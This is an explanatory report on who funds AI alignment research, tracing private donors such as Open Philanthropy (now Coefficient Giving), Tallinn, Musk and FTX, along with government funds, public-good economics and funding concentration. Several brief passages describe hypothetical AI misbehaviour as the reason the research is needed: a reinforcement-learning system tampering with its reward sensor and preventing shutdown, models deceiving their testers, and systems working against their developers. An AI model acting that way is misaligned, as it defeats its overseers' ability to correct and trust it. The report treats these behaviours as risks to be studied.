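# Who pays for AI alignment research: private foundations, wealthy donors and governments

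## What is alignment research, and who might pay for it?

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including as the systems become more capable than people. AI companies do much of it themselves. Outside the companies, most of the money has come from a few private donors, above all Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. They give through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Governments began funding the research later, and their spending has grown quickly in 2026.

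Official definitions of alignment vary little. The UK government, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), describes it as "steering advanced AI systems to reliably act as we intend them to". Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and pays for research, adds that the systems should stay under human oversight and control. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) also argues for working on the problem now because methods that work for today's models may not work for future ones.

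One of those 60 projects is about optimisers, the procedures that train an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers step by step until its outputs score well. Many different settings of the numbers can score about equally well, and with present optimisers it is hard to know in advance which one training will reach. This matters for alignment because two models with the same test scores may behave differently in a situation that nobody tested. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford University are working on an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca. Its behaviour follows a known probability distribution, so a researcher could in principle calculate how likely training is to reach one kind of solution, and then change the odds. The project will test the method at a meaningful scale and examine whether its predictability gives researchers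 practical control, for instance to steer training toward a complicated solution that is aligned and away from a simpler one that is not.

AI safety funding is much broader than alignment funding. It also covers testing models for dangerous abilities, policy work and training new staff. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published shortly before the name change, gives examples of all of these: a benchmark for hacking skills, public data on the growth of AI, think-tank studies of chip security, scholarships, and online courses for more than 4,500 people. Only some of these grants would count as alignment research.

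Figures for a funder's spending can differ greatly depending on the category counted. In July 2025 the news outlet Transformer, whose main funder is Open Philanthropy, estimated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, based on Transformer's own analysis. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform on which donors fund projects in public, puts the same organisation's AI safety donations in 2025 at $409 million. The figures cover different years as well as different categories, so the first can't be read as a share of the second.

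### The three payers

Alignment research gives an AI company a better product. Customers will pay more for a model that does what they ask, and the company can keep its findings to itself. Companies sometimes fund outside researchers too. In February 2026, OpenAI put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, the AISI's grant fund. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said that no organisation working alone will solve the hardest problems and that the field needs independent teams testing different assumptions. OpenAI says its money does not influence which projects are selected and only increases the number the fund can afford. The timing is consistent with this, since the proposals had already gone through expert review.

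A government that funds alignment research gets safer technology for its citizens and, it hopes, economic growth. When it announced OpenAI's contribution, the UK government argued that progress on alignment would raise public trust, which would lead more people to adopt AI and so bring productivity, faster medical scans and jobs. It also mentioned global safety, which powerful models could threaten if their behaviour became hard to predict or control. Ministers write press releases to justify spending, so this one may be a poor guide to their motives, but most of the benefits it lists are for Britain.

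Private donors get neither revenue nor votes from funding alignment research, though some may enjoy the influence. They usually say they want to prevent harm. Open Philanthropy, for example, introduced a list of research areas it wanted to support by pointing to the risk that AI systems might pursue goals no one gave them and harm people in the process.

Non-industry money comes from governments and private donors. Industry money comes from companies that build AI models or sell the chips and computing they run on. This report classifies money by its original source, whichever body hands out the grant. OpenAI's £5.6 million is therefore industry money, even though a British government body chose the recipients. The computing that the chip maker Nvidia promised in October 2026 to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents, valued at $250 million over five years, also counts as industry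 money.

Some funders are hard to classify as industry or non-industry. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, but its giving counts as industry funding because it owns a large stake in OpenAI and one of the company's co-founders runs its programme on AI risks. Coefficient Giving invests in some for-profit AI companies, but according to Manifund it said in October 2026 that by default it and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, keep no stake in them and donate the shares to a malaria charity. Its money therefore counts as non-industry. An individual who owns shares in an AI company still counts as a private donor, though the shares are worth mentioning where they bear on a grant. Some funders are stricter about whose money they accept. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, takes none from major AI companies, their employees or governments.

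Pooled funds are harder to sort by type of payer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists the British, Canadian and Australian AI institutes as backers, alongside charities such as Schmidt Sciences and companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a study of alignment training, acknowledges grants from both this fund and Coefficient Giving. A single paper may therefore be funded by all three types of payer, in proportions that outsiders could not determine.

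### Why a public good gets too little money

Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they paid, and if one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. Fish in the ocean fail the second condition, because a fish that one boat catches is gone for the others. Academic journals meet the second condition but not the first, because a publisher can shut out readers who do not subscribe. Economists call these club goods.

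Published alignment research fits the definition well. If Silverstein and Ganguli's method works, any AI developer can use the paper without preventing others from using it, and people who have never heard of it will be a little safer. The inputs do not fit because, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, a researcher or a chip that works on one project cannot work on another at the same time. A company can also keep its findings secret, which makes them a club good, at least for a while.

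How much of a public good should people buy? The economist Paul Samuelson gave the standard answer in 1954. Add up what the next dollar of spending is worth to each person who benefits, and keep spending until the total has fallen to one dollar. For a loaf of bread only the eater's benefit counts. For a public good everybody's counts, because they all consume the same thing. If G is the amount already spent and b₁(G), b₂(G) and so on are the benefits that the next dollar brings to each of n beneficiaries, spending is at the right level when

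b₁(G) + b₂(G) + … + bₙ(G) = 1.

Underprovision is spending below that level, where one more dollar would still bring everyone together more than a dollar of benefit.

Suppose a dollar of alignment research is worth 30 cents to each of ten countries, or three dollars in total. A country that pays the dollar itself loses 70 cents, while a country that lets another pay gains 30 cents for free. Each country does better by keeping its dollar, whatever the others do. If all ten consider only their own interests, the research never happens, even though each would come out 20 cents ahead if they all put in ten cents.

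The gain from each extra dollar will shrink as spending grows, because the best projects are funded first. If each country's gain of 30 cents per dollar falls by one cent for every $10 million already spent, then after $200 million the next dollar is worth ten cents to each country and one dollar to all ten together. By Samuelson's rule, they should stop there. Countries that act alone spend nothing. The surplus they give up falls from two dollars on the first dollar of spending to zero on the last, which averages one dollar per dollar, or $200 million in all.

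The result changes when countries are unequal, as real ones are. The economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for a group in which some member gains enough from a public good to pay for it regardless of what the others do. Suppose one of the ten countries is home to the leading AI companies and gains $1.20 from the first dollar, with its gain falling on the same schedule as everyone else's. It will pay for research by itself while the other nine ride free. However, it will stop after $200 million, when its own gain from the next dollar has fallen to a dollar. That next dollar would still be worth $1.90 to the ten countries together, and the best total for them is $290 million. A rich country that follows its own interest may therefore fund a good deal of alignment research, but still too little.

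Companies weigh an even narrower set of costs and benefits. As Blomquist and colleagues put it, a company bears the costs of its safety measures but cannot capture all of the benefits. But safety research often overlaps with research that makes models more capable. The Stanford project, for example, will also test whether a change to one component of modern AI models makes training faster and the results better. If it does, companies have an ordinary commercial reason to pay for such work. The public-good argument is strongest for research with no such side benefit, such as research on how to oversee systems that nobody has built yet.

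Missing safety work can also be seen as a cost that a company imposes on other people when its product endangers them, as a factory does with smoke, rather than as a public good that nobody has bought. On this view, the law should make developers pay for the work instead of leaving it to taxpayers or donors. Blomquist and colleagues want broad cooperation on safety, but they add that it must not weaken the accountability of the leading developers. The two views seem partly compatible, since a developer can fairly pay to make its own models safe, but no single company is responsible for the lack of general knowledge about aligning future systems.

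This argument gives a reason to expect too little spending, but it doesn't show how much more should be spent. The 30-cent figure is made up, and the real benefits of a dollar of alignment research are very uncertain.

### Why a donor may pay anyway

A private donor who cares equally about people in all ten countries counts all three dollars of benefit from the first dollar of research, so she pays for it. If she is rich enough and has no better use for the money, she will fund the full $200 million herself.

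The donor usually has other uses for her money. If a malaria charity would produce two dollars of benefit per dollar, she should give there once the next dollar spent on alignment research would produce less than that, which in the example happens after $100 million. Coefficient Giving faces this kind of choice in practice, since AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. Even a perfectly impartial donor may therefore leave a public good underfunded. Whether her giving leads governments to give less is a separate question.

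Funders differ even more in what they will support when some of them count benefits to future people. Suppose each dollar spent on a project brings 80 cents of benefit to everyone now alive and another 40 cents to people not yet born. A government that considered everyone alive, in every country, would still reject the project, but a donor who gave equal weight to later generations would fund it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises giving by donors including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, states its purpose as supporting the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, which includes future people and, on its face, animals. Elected governments answer mostly to living voters, and a company's shareholders want a return within a few years.

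AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, was already treating the development of friendly AI as a global public good. It observed that self-interest moves people much more strongly than the common good does, in both national and international politics. That seems right as a tendency, but it is easy to overstate, since Britain's grants go to researchers in eight countries and the results benefit people in many more. When donors also count benefits to people not yet born, nobody can check their estimates, and a large enough estimate can justify almost any grant.

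### Who handles the donors' money

Wealthy donors rarely pick research projects themselves, and usually rely on four kinds of intermediary. A foundation is a legal body that holds a donor's money to give away, as Good Ventures has done for Tuna and Moskovitz since 2011. A grantmaker employs staff who find and judge projects, then award or recommend grants. Coefficient Giving does this, mainly with the couple's money. A donor adviser helps wealthy people plan their giving but leaves the final decision to them. Longview Philanthropy, a London organisation that the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, moves most of its money this way. A regranter receives money from a donor and chooses the final recipients, as individual "regrantors" do on Manifund's platform.

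One organisation can do several of these jobs. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving was also advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, and Longview runs its own funds. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, received a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025 and now makes small grants to people who want to move into the field. Money passed on in this way can be counted in both organisations' totals, and Manifund warns that its own table includes some double counting of this kind.

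## How did a few donors become its main funders outside the AI companies?

Donors were funding alignment work long before there was much of a field. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI aims to develop formal tools for designing safer and more reliable AI systems, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways of helping others. Several later donors came to AI through that movement.

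Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was MIRI's best-known early backer. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* places the start of his donations between 2004 and 2009. The Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, an undated profile and a weak source, reports that he offered $100,000 in February 2006 to match other people's donations, and half of a $400,000 matching fund in May 2007. It also says he thought a technological singularity, the point at which machines overtake people and progress becomes too fast to predict, was important and desirable. Later donors gave a different motive, the fear of catastrophe.

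Jaan Tallinn has given MIRI about as much as the Thiel Foundation. MIRI's *Top Contributors* list from April 2026 shows all-time totals of $1,631,447 for Tallinn and $1,627,000 for the Thiel Foundation. Tallinn's total includes any matching money that his gifts brought in, so he may have given somewhat less himself. The list doesn't date the gifts, but it places Tallinn among donors from the past five years and the Thiel Foundation among past supporters. Tallinn also helped found the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Boston and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

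These gifts were large for MIRI, whose entire income in 2014 was $1,237,557, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 survey of the field. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied AI among other threats to humanity, had a budget of about $1 million. Governments funded AI research in general, but the survey listed no government among the funders of work on these risks.

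### Musk's $10 million

In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, and many leading researchers signed its open letter asking for work on making AI "robust and beneficial". Days later Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million. According to the announcement in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he said he agreed with the leading researchers who were calling AI safety important. The Cambridge centre, which Musk advised, said at the time that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as law and economics.

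FLI set aside about $6 million for an open competition. Nearly 300 teams applied, asking for about $100 million in total. Staff of the Open Philanthropy Project, as Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmaker was then called, read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised them and later co-founded Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded, and in August 2015 Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000.

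Open Philanthropy had a second reason for its grant. FLI had to spend Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project would use part of the first year's money and leave the same share of the next two years' money unassigned. The extra grant let FLI accept shorter projects, and Open Philanthropy also persuaded several applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period.

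The competition paid for 37 projects. Three developed ways for AI systems to learn what people want by observing their behaviour, which is alignment research by any definition. Others dealt with the economic effects of AI or with human control of autonomous weapons. The Oxford and Cambridge centres received £1 million for technical and policy research, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

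Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that the extra proposals would have won money from the competition without its grant, but fairly likely that some would have found it elsewhere. It was at least as concerned that a string of rejections might permanently discourage the academics who had applied from working on the subject. It also acknowledged that FLI had told finalists requests for less than $100,000 had a better chance, and that some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds. Deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, was somewhat under-represented among the winners, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were part of the reason. The only other money in the competition was Musk's gift, so no government helped fund it.

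### How Open Philanthropy chose AI risk

Tuna left her job as a reporter at the Wall Street Journal in 2011 to work full-time on giving away the couple's fortune. She spent a year interviewing hundreds of experts, many of whom told her to support causes she felt passionate about. According to Forbes India, she ignored that advice and chose causes by three tests: how many people a problem affects, how few others are working on it, and whether a donor can make real progress. The couple's foundation worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Open Philanthropy began as a project inside GiveWell and became independent in 2017.

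GiveWell had been talking to MIRI and to Tallinn since 2011, partly because its readers kept showing interest in MIRI. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who went on to run Open Philanthropy, published objections to MIRI's thinking, including the argument that the first advanced AI might be a tool that analyses information without pursuing goals. Open Philanthropy nevertheless made AI risk one of its priorities in March 2015, and in May 2016 Karnofsky announced that it would be a major priority that year.

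Karnofsky's 2016 essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which has the same title as the survey, made the case using the same three tests. He put the chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years at 10% or more, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, since he expected people to take precautions. But a one-in-ten chance that the work will matter only divides its expected value by ten, and he judged the stakes high enough to make up for that.

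On how neglected the field was, he reported that Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, a new nonprofit AI research company, and said he knew of no other private funder of similar size. Some government funders were interested but seemed to him to "operate under heavy constraints".

His biggest doubt had been whether anyone could do useful work so early. Discussions of specific technical problems changed his mind. One problem concerned reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize a numerical reward. For a capable enough system, the surest way to do this might be to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and to stop people from switching the system off. Researchers could start on this problem before such a system existed. He argued that even if their results turned out to be useless, more people would have the right training when the danger came closer.

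Open Philanthropy sought outside views on this reasoning by asking 35 AI researchers for a conversation, and 25 agreed. It met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, but a few well-known researchers whom it suspected of being sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably leans towards agreement. Karnofsky listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. In Karnofsky (2016), *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, he explained that the organisation deliberately gave great weight to the judgement of individual leaders when it chose causes. Here the judgement was largely his own, and a government agency would have found it hard to move so much money on the same basis.

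### Universities, MIRI and OpenAI

The first big university grant came in August 2016, when Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to help launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy argued in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* that an academic centre could help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to enter. FLI and the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, also contributed, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. A renewal in 2021 added $11,955,246 over another five years for research and student training, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

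In October 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* describes the grant as general support, which MIRI could spend as it saw fit. Open Philanthropy's gifts to MIRI eventually reached $15.9 million, nearly ten times what MIRI credits to either Thiel or Tallinn.

The grant to OpenAI was much larger and different in kind. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy made its own proposal, and in March 2017 it announced $30 million over three years, with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Most of OpenAI's work at the time went into making AI more capable, and Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) justifies the grant by the influence that came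 with it. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that worked only on risk. OpenAI also had other sources of money, so Open Philanthropy was comfortable with the share it was paying.

The same page discloses that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

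Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted the $30 million grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI did not need the money and mainly gained approval from a respected funder of safety work. Years later, in an interview quoted in an EA Forum thread on donors' funding of AI labs, Karnofsky said the board seat had let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early stage, though he acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has done the world more harm than good. Both claims are hard to test because nobody can observe how OpenAI would have behaved without him on the board. It is clearer that the grant should not count as spending on alignment research, since OpenAI was free to use it for anything.

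The same goes for an even bigger grant of $55 million over five years, which launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* calls the centre a think tank for policy analysis. The centre says a later increase of $42 million brought its total funding to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025.

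Government spending on alignment research in these years is hard to estimate. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, gives a conservative guess of about $1 million a year for all academic funding outside the donors' grants, with an upper bound of $64 million. It counts only research on risks from advanced AI.

By his count, Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety by then. The average grant was $1.67 million but the median was only $257,000, so a few very large grants account for much of the money. Its 2023 grants included $6.9 million to Epoch, which tracks trends in AI, and $4 million to the Center for AI Safety. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, got $2.6 million to study how models work internally.

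### Tallinn's fund and the Long-Term Future Fund

Tallinn now gives mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which made its first grants in 2019 and usually holds two funding rounds a year. McAleese estimates that the fund has given about $53 million to AI safety. Its grants are typically smaller than Open Philanthropy's, with a median of $100,000. In 2023 it gave $882,000 to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and $325,000 to the team at the Alignment Research Center that evaluated models for dangerous abilities. MIRI has received $3.4 million from the fund, about twice what MIRI credits to Tallinn by name.

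The Long-Term Future Fund supports people whom larger funders would mostly overlook. It began making grants in 2017, and its median AI safety grant is $25,000, enough to support one person through several months of independent study or research. By the time of McAleese's count, it had given about $20 million, roughly half of it to AI safety. It is only partly a separate source of money, because Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of its income in 2022. Direct donations supplied about half.

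People who had grown rich from cryptocurrency were giving too. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million, more than twelve times its total income in 2014. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it $4 million that year. FLI received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, which McAleese leaves out of his chart of the field's funding because the sum is so large.

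### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the most prominent of the new donors. He was a committed effective altruist, and the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022, aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects. McAleese estimates that it gave about $20 million to AI safety projects by June and $32 million by August, compared with about $10 million that the Long-Term Future Fund had spent on AI safety over several years.

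The grants included $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit, to build Elicit, an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, to research the theory of alignment. A training scheme for students received $490,000, and AI Impacts received $250,000 for a survey on when AI might outperform people. Only Levine's grant is clearly for alignment research.

The fund's money came from Bankman-Fried's businesses. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, which could not pay them. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its promises. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, nine months after the fund had opened. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and he is now in prison.

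Grantees who had been promised money but not yet paid received nothing. Many who had been paid after 11 August had to return the money, because American bankruptcy law allows a failed company's estate to reclaim certain payments made shortly before the collapse. The estate can also reclaim some transfers made up to two years earlier, so even groups paid in the spring could not be certain of keeping their grants. Teams that had already spent the money on salaries were worse off than those that still had it. McAleese warns that his totals may be too high, since the fund may never have paid some of the grants in its database.

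The loss also affected people who had never applied to the fund, because other grantmakers had expected it to keep giving for years. In July 2023 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote that the field's grantmakers were now short of money, though until recently they had lacked good projects to fund. In September Linchuan Zhang, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, estimated that that fund would be short about $450,000 a month for the next six months.

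FTX's collapse was probably not the only cause, because at the same time Open Philanthropy was changing how it supported the Long-Term Future Fund and more people were looking for grants. Still, the collapse removed the one donor who might have rivalled Moskovitz and Tuna. In 2023 Open Philanthropy was probably the world's largest funder of AI safety, and Tallinn's fund came second.

Governments were only beginning to fund alignment research. In 2022 Britain announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI, with safety as one topic among many. In 2023 it promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, and the US National Science Foundation opened a $20 million safety programme, with Open Philanthropy paying a quarter of it.

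### The change of name

On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. It said it wanted to help more funders increase their impact, and that the "co" stands for working with several donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The organisation offers free advice to people who want to give large sums, and it is turning its existing programmes into funds that others can join. Tuna told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that she had always wanted to build something that could serve many donors besides Moskovitz and herself.

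Donors other than Good Ventures were already giving on the organisation's advice before it changed its name. They gave more than $100 million in 2024, and Coefficient Giving said the figure had more than doubled in 2025. These donors included Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Lucy Southworth, who is married to the Google co-founder Larry Page.

The Chronicle reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, mostly for global health. Very little of it was for AI. Two funds of more than $100 million each, one to reduce lead poisoning and the other to promote economic growth, had already opened to several donors. AI safety still relied on Moskovitz and Tuna. Open Philanthropy's AI grants from its last year under the old name include $5.4 million for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, $3.6 million for research on AI trends at the Massachusetts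 Institute of Technology, and $885,000 for AI safety research at the University of Texas at Austin. Four months before the name change, the British government had announced the £15 million Alignment Project.

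## How much do the donors give, and how concentrated is it?

Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the money that the main private funders put into AI safety in 2025, and it will probably provide a little over half in 2026. Both shares come from a funder bulletin that Manifund began publishing in mid-2026 and keeps revising, so the table below compares the July and 1 November estimates. The estimates cover AI safety funding, which is broader than alignment research, and exclude governments.

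| Funder ($ millions) | 2025, July estimate | 2026, July estimate | 2025, November estimate | 2026, November estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | 409 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 60 | 200 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | not listed | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | 35 | 64 |
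| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | 10 | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not listed | not listed | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 554 | 1,793 | 566 | 1,852 |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 56% | 72% | 54% |

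The shares are $400 million out of $554 million for 2025 and $1,000 million out of $1,793 million for 2026. In July, Manifund gave only one yearly estimate each for the Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so the table uses those estimates for both years. Without those two funds, Coefficient Giving's share of 2025 would be 74%.

The smaller funders include Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Another, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, pools several donors' money to fill urgent gaps. Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, helps donors give together on the advice of part-time evaluators. The GTR fund in Berlin distributes money from Jan Beckers, a technology investor.

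Economists often measure concentration by squaring each funder's share and adding up the squares. One divided by that sum is the number of equal-sized funders that would make the field equally concentrated. In the November estimates, this number rises from 1.8 for 2025 to 3.0 for 2026. Some of the rise comes from more complete data, since Manifund has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which had already given away more than $30 million in its first 18 months.

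Without the OpenAI Foundation, which counts as an industry funder, Coefficient Giving's share of the November total for 2026 rises from 54% to 62%. Moskovitz also gives through other channels. He is paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, not far below Tallinn's $34 million, and he tentatively promised Lightcone Commons about $5 million for its first round. Adding these gifts brings the couple's share of the non-industry money to about 65%, assuming all of Coefficient Giving's billion comes from Good Ventures. Luke Muehlhauser, one of Coefficient Giving's senior grantmakers, told readers to expect this in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026).

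### What the $400 million counts

Manifund calculated its 2025 figure by adding up two public lists of Coefficient Giving's grants. As of November, the lists showed 189 grants worth $324 million for the year from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and 43 worth $85 million from the GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund. Judging by its name, the second fund isn't confined to AI.

Coefficient Giving has published narrower totals. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field), compared with $168 million in 2024. For technical AI safety alone, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants, and $46 million in 2024. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a recruitment notice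 for the technical team from MATS, which trains new safety researchers, also puts the 2025 total at more than $150 million.

Coefficient Giving's spending on alignment research in 2025 was therefore probably no more than $157 million, or 38% of the $409 million. It may well have been less, because technical safety can include tests for dangerous abilities as well as alignment research. Transformer's estimate of $12 million for alignment and oversight covered the year to July 2025, when much of the 2025 increase may not yet have shown up in public grants.

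Coefficient Giving is still the dominant funder by the narrower figure. All the other funders in the November table gave a total of $157 million in 2025, the same amount as its technical giving. Even if all of their money had gone to technical work, Coefficient Giving would have supplied half the total. Its real share was probably higher, because the others fund plenty of non-technical work. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws and speed limits on AI development, and Macroscopic's only named AI programme is on governance.

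The public lists also leave grants out. Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025, $351 million, is more than the $324 million listed for its entire main AI fund. The gap is much larger for 2026. By November the two lists showed only $287 million, and did not yet include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, or more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical lab that studies how to control AI systems that might work against their developers. Listed totals can also fall. The 2025 figure for the GCR fund dropped from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because staff changed the dates or categories of some grants.

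Double counting is a smaller problem. BlueDot Impact's $11 million for 2026 comes partly from Coefficient Giving. The Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $2.8 million this year through Manifund's platform, and the Long-Term Future Fund contributed about $2 million to Lightcone Commons before closing. Removing all three sums, including all of BlueDot's, would lower the 2026 total by less than 1%.

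Combining funders' records with recipients' announcements carries a greater risk of counting the same money twice, so the two have to be matched. For example, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, announced more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which all appear in Manifund's table.

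Trace, a grants database that Manifund launched in August 2026, combines itemised grants with estimates. According to *Announcing Trace*, it listed $2.8 billion of AI safety funding across all years at launch. By November the total was $3.5 billion. Much of that growth must come from newly found or newly estimated grants as well as new giving. Manifund warns that AI software assigned most of the cause labels and may have made mistakes, and that the totals for funders who don't report their giving are guesses. For the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Trace itemises only 9% of an estimated $47 million.

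### How firm are the 2026 figures?

The 2026 estimates mix targets, promises and extrapolations. In March, Coefficient Giving's chief executive warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically, but by September the organisation was on track to commit more than $1 billion. It committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

Sources also differ on what the billion covers. Muehlhauser meant AI grants from Good Ventures, with other donors' money on top. The September announcement applied the figure to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and reported more than $150 million for biosecurity separately. Manifund's profile calls it an allocation to catastrophic risks, which would normally include biosecurity.

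Some of the money committed in 2026 will be spent in later years. Coefficient Giving has approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, and the Redwood grant covers two years. Epoch AI's list of donations shows $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, a third of the full grant, which looks like the first year's instalment. A total based on commitments would count all $68 million in 2026. When a funder is growing fast, counting multi-year grants this way makes the latest year's funding look larger than the work done that year.

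Manifund's estimate of Longview's giving changed the most. In July, Manifund noticed that the lifetime total on Longview's website had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Manifund doubled that $177 million increase to get about $350 million for the year. In November it used $200 million, a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. If the $350 million estimate was right, Coefficient Giving's share of the November total falls to 50%.

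The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is also an estimate. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, a programme that covers biological and cyber threats as well as the safety of AI models. By November it had not published a list of the grants. The Navigation Fund, Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund thinks the fund never gave the money.

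These uncertainties make the 54% much less reliable than the 72%. For 2025, the missing grants and the inclusion of other risks shift the share in opposite directions, and the gaps elsewhere are small. For example, adding the $7.1 million that the Future of Life Institute gave that year would lower the share by only about one percentage point.

### The comparison with climate

Funding for AI safety was small until recently. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* collects earlier estimates: about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017, about $40 million from effective altruists in 2019, and between $10 million and $50 million for work on AI risk in 2020. For 2023, he counted $46 million from Open Philanthropy, about $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy gave 57% of the total for those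 three. Its figure for technical safety in 2024 is also $46 million, but McAleese's 2023 figure covers a wider category.

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, argued that AI safety still received little funding compared with other large risks. It estimated that philanthropic funding for climate risk mitigation was $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times the 2024 total for AI safety and security. Dividing by 20 gives $450 million to $750 million for AI.

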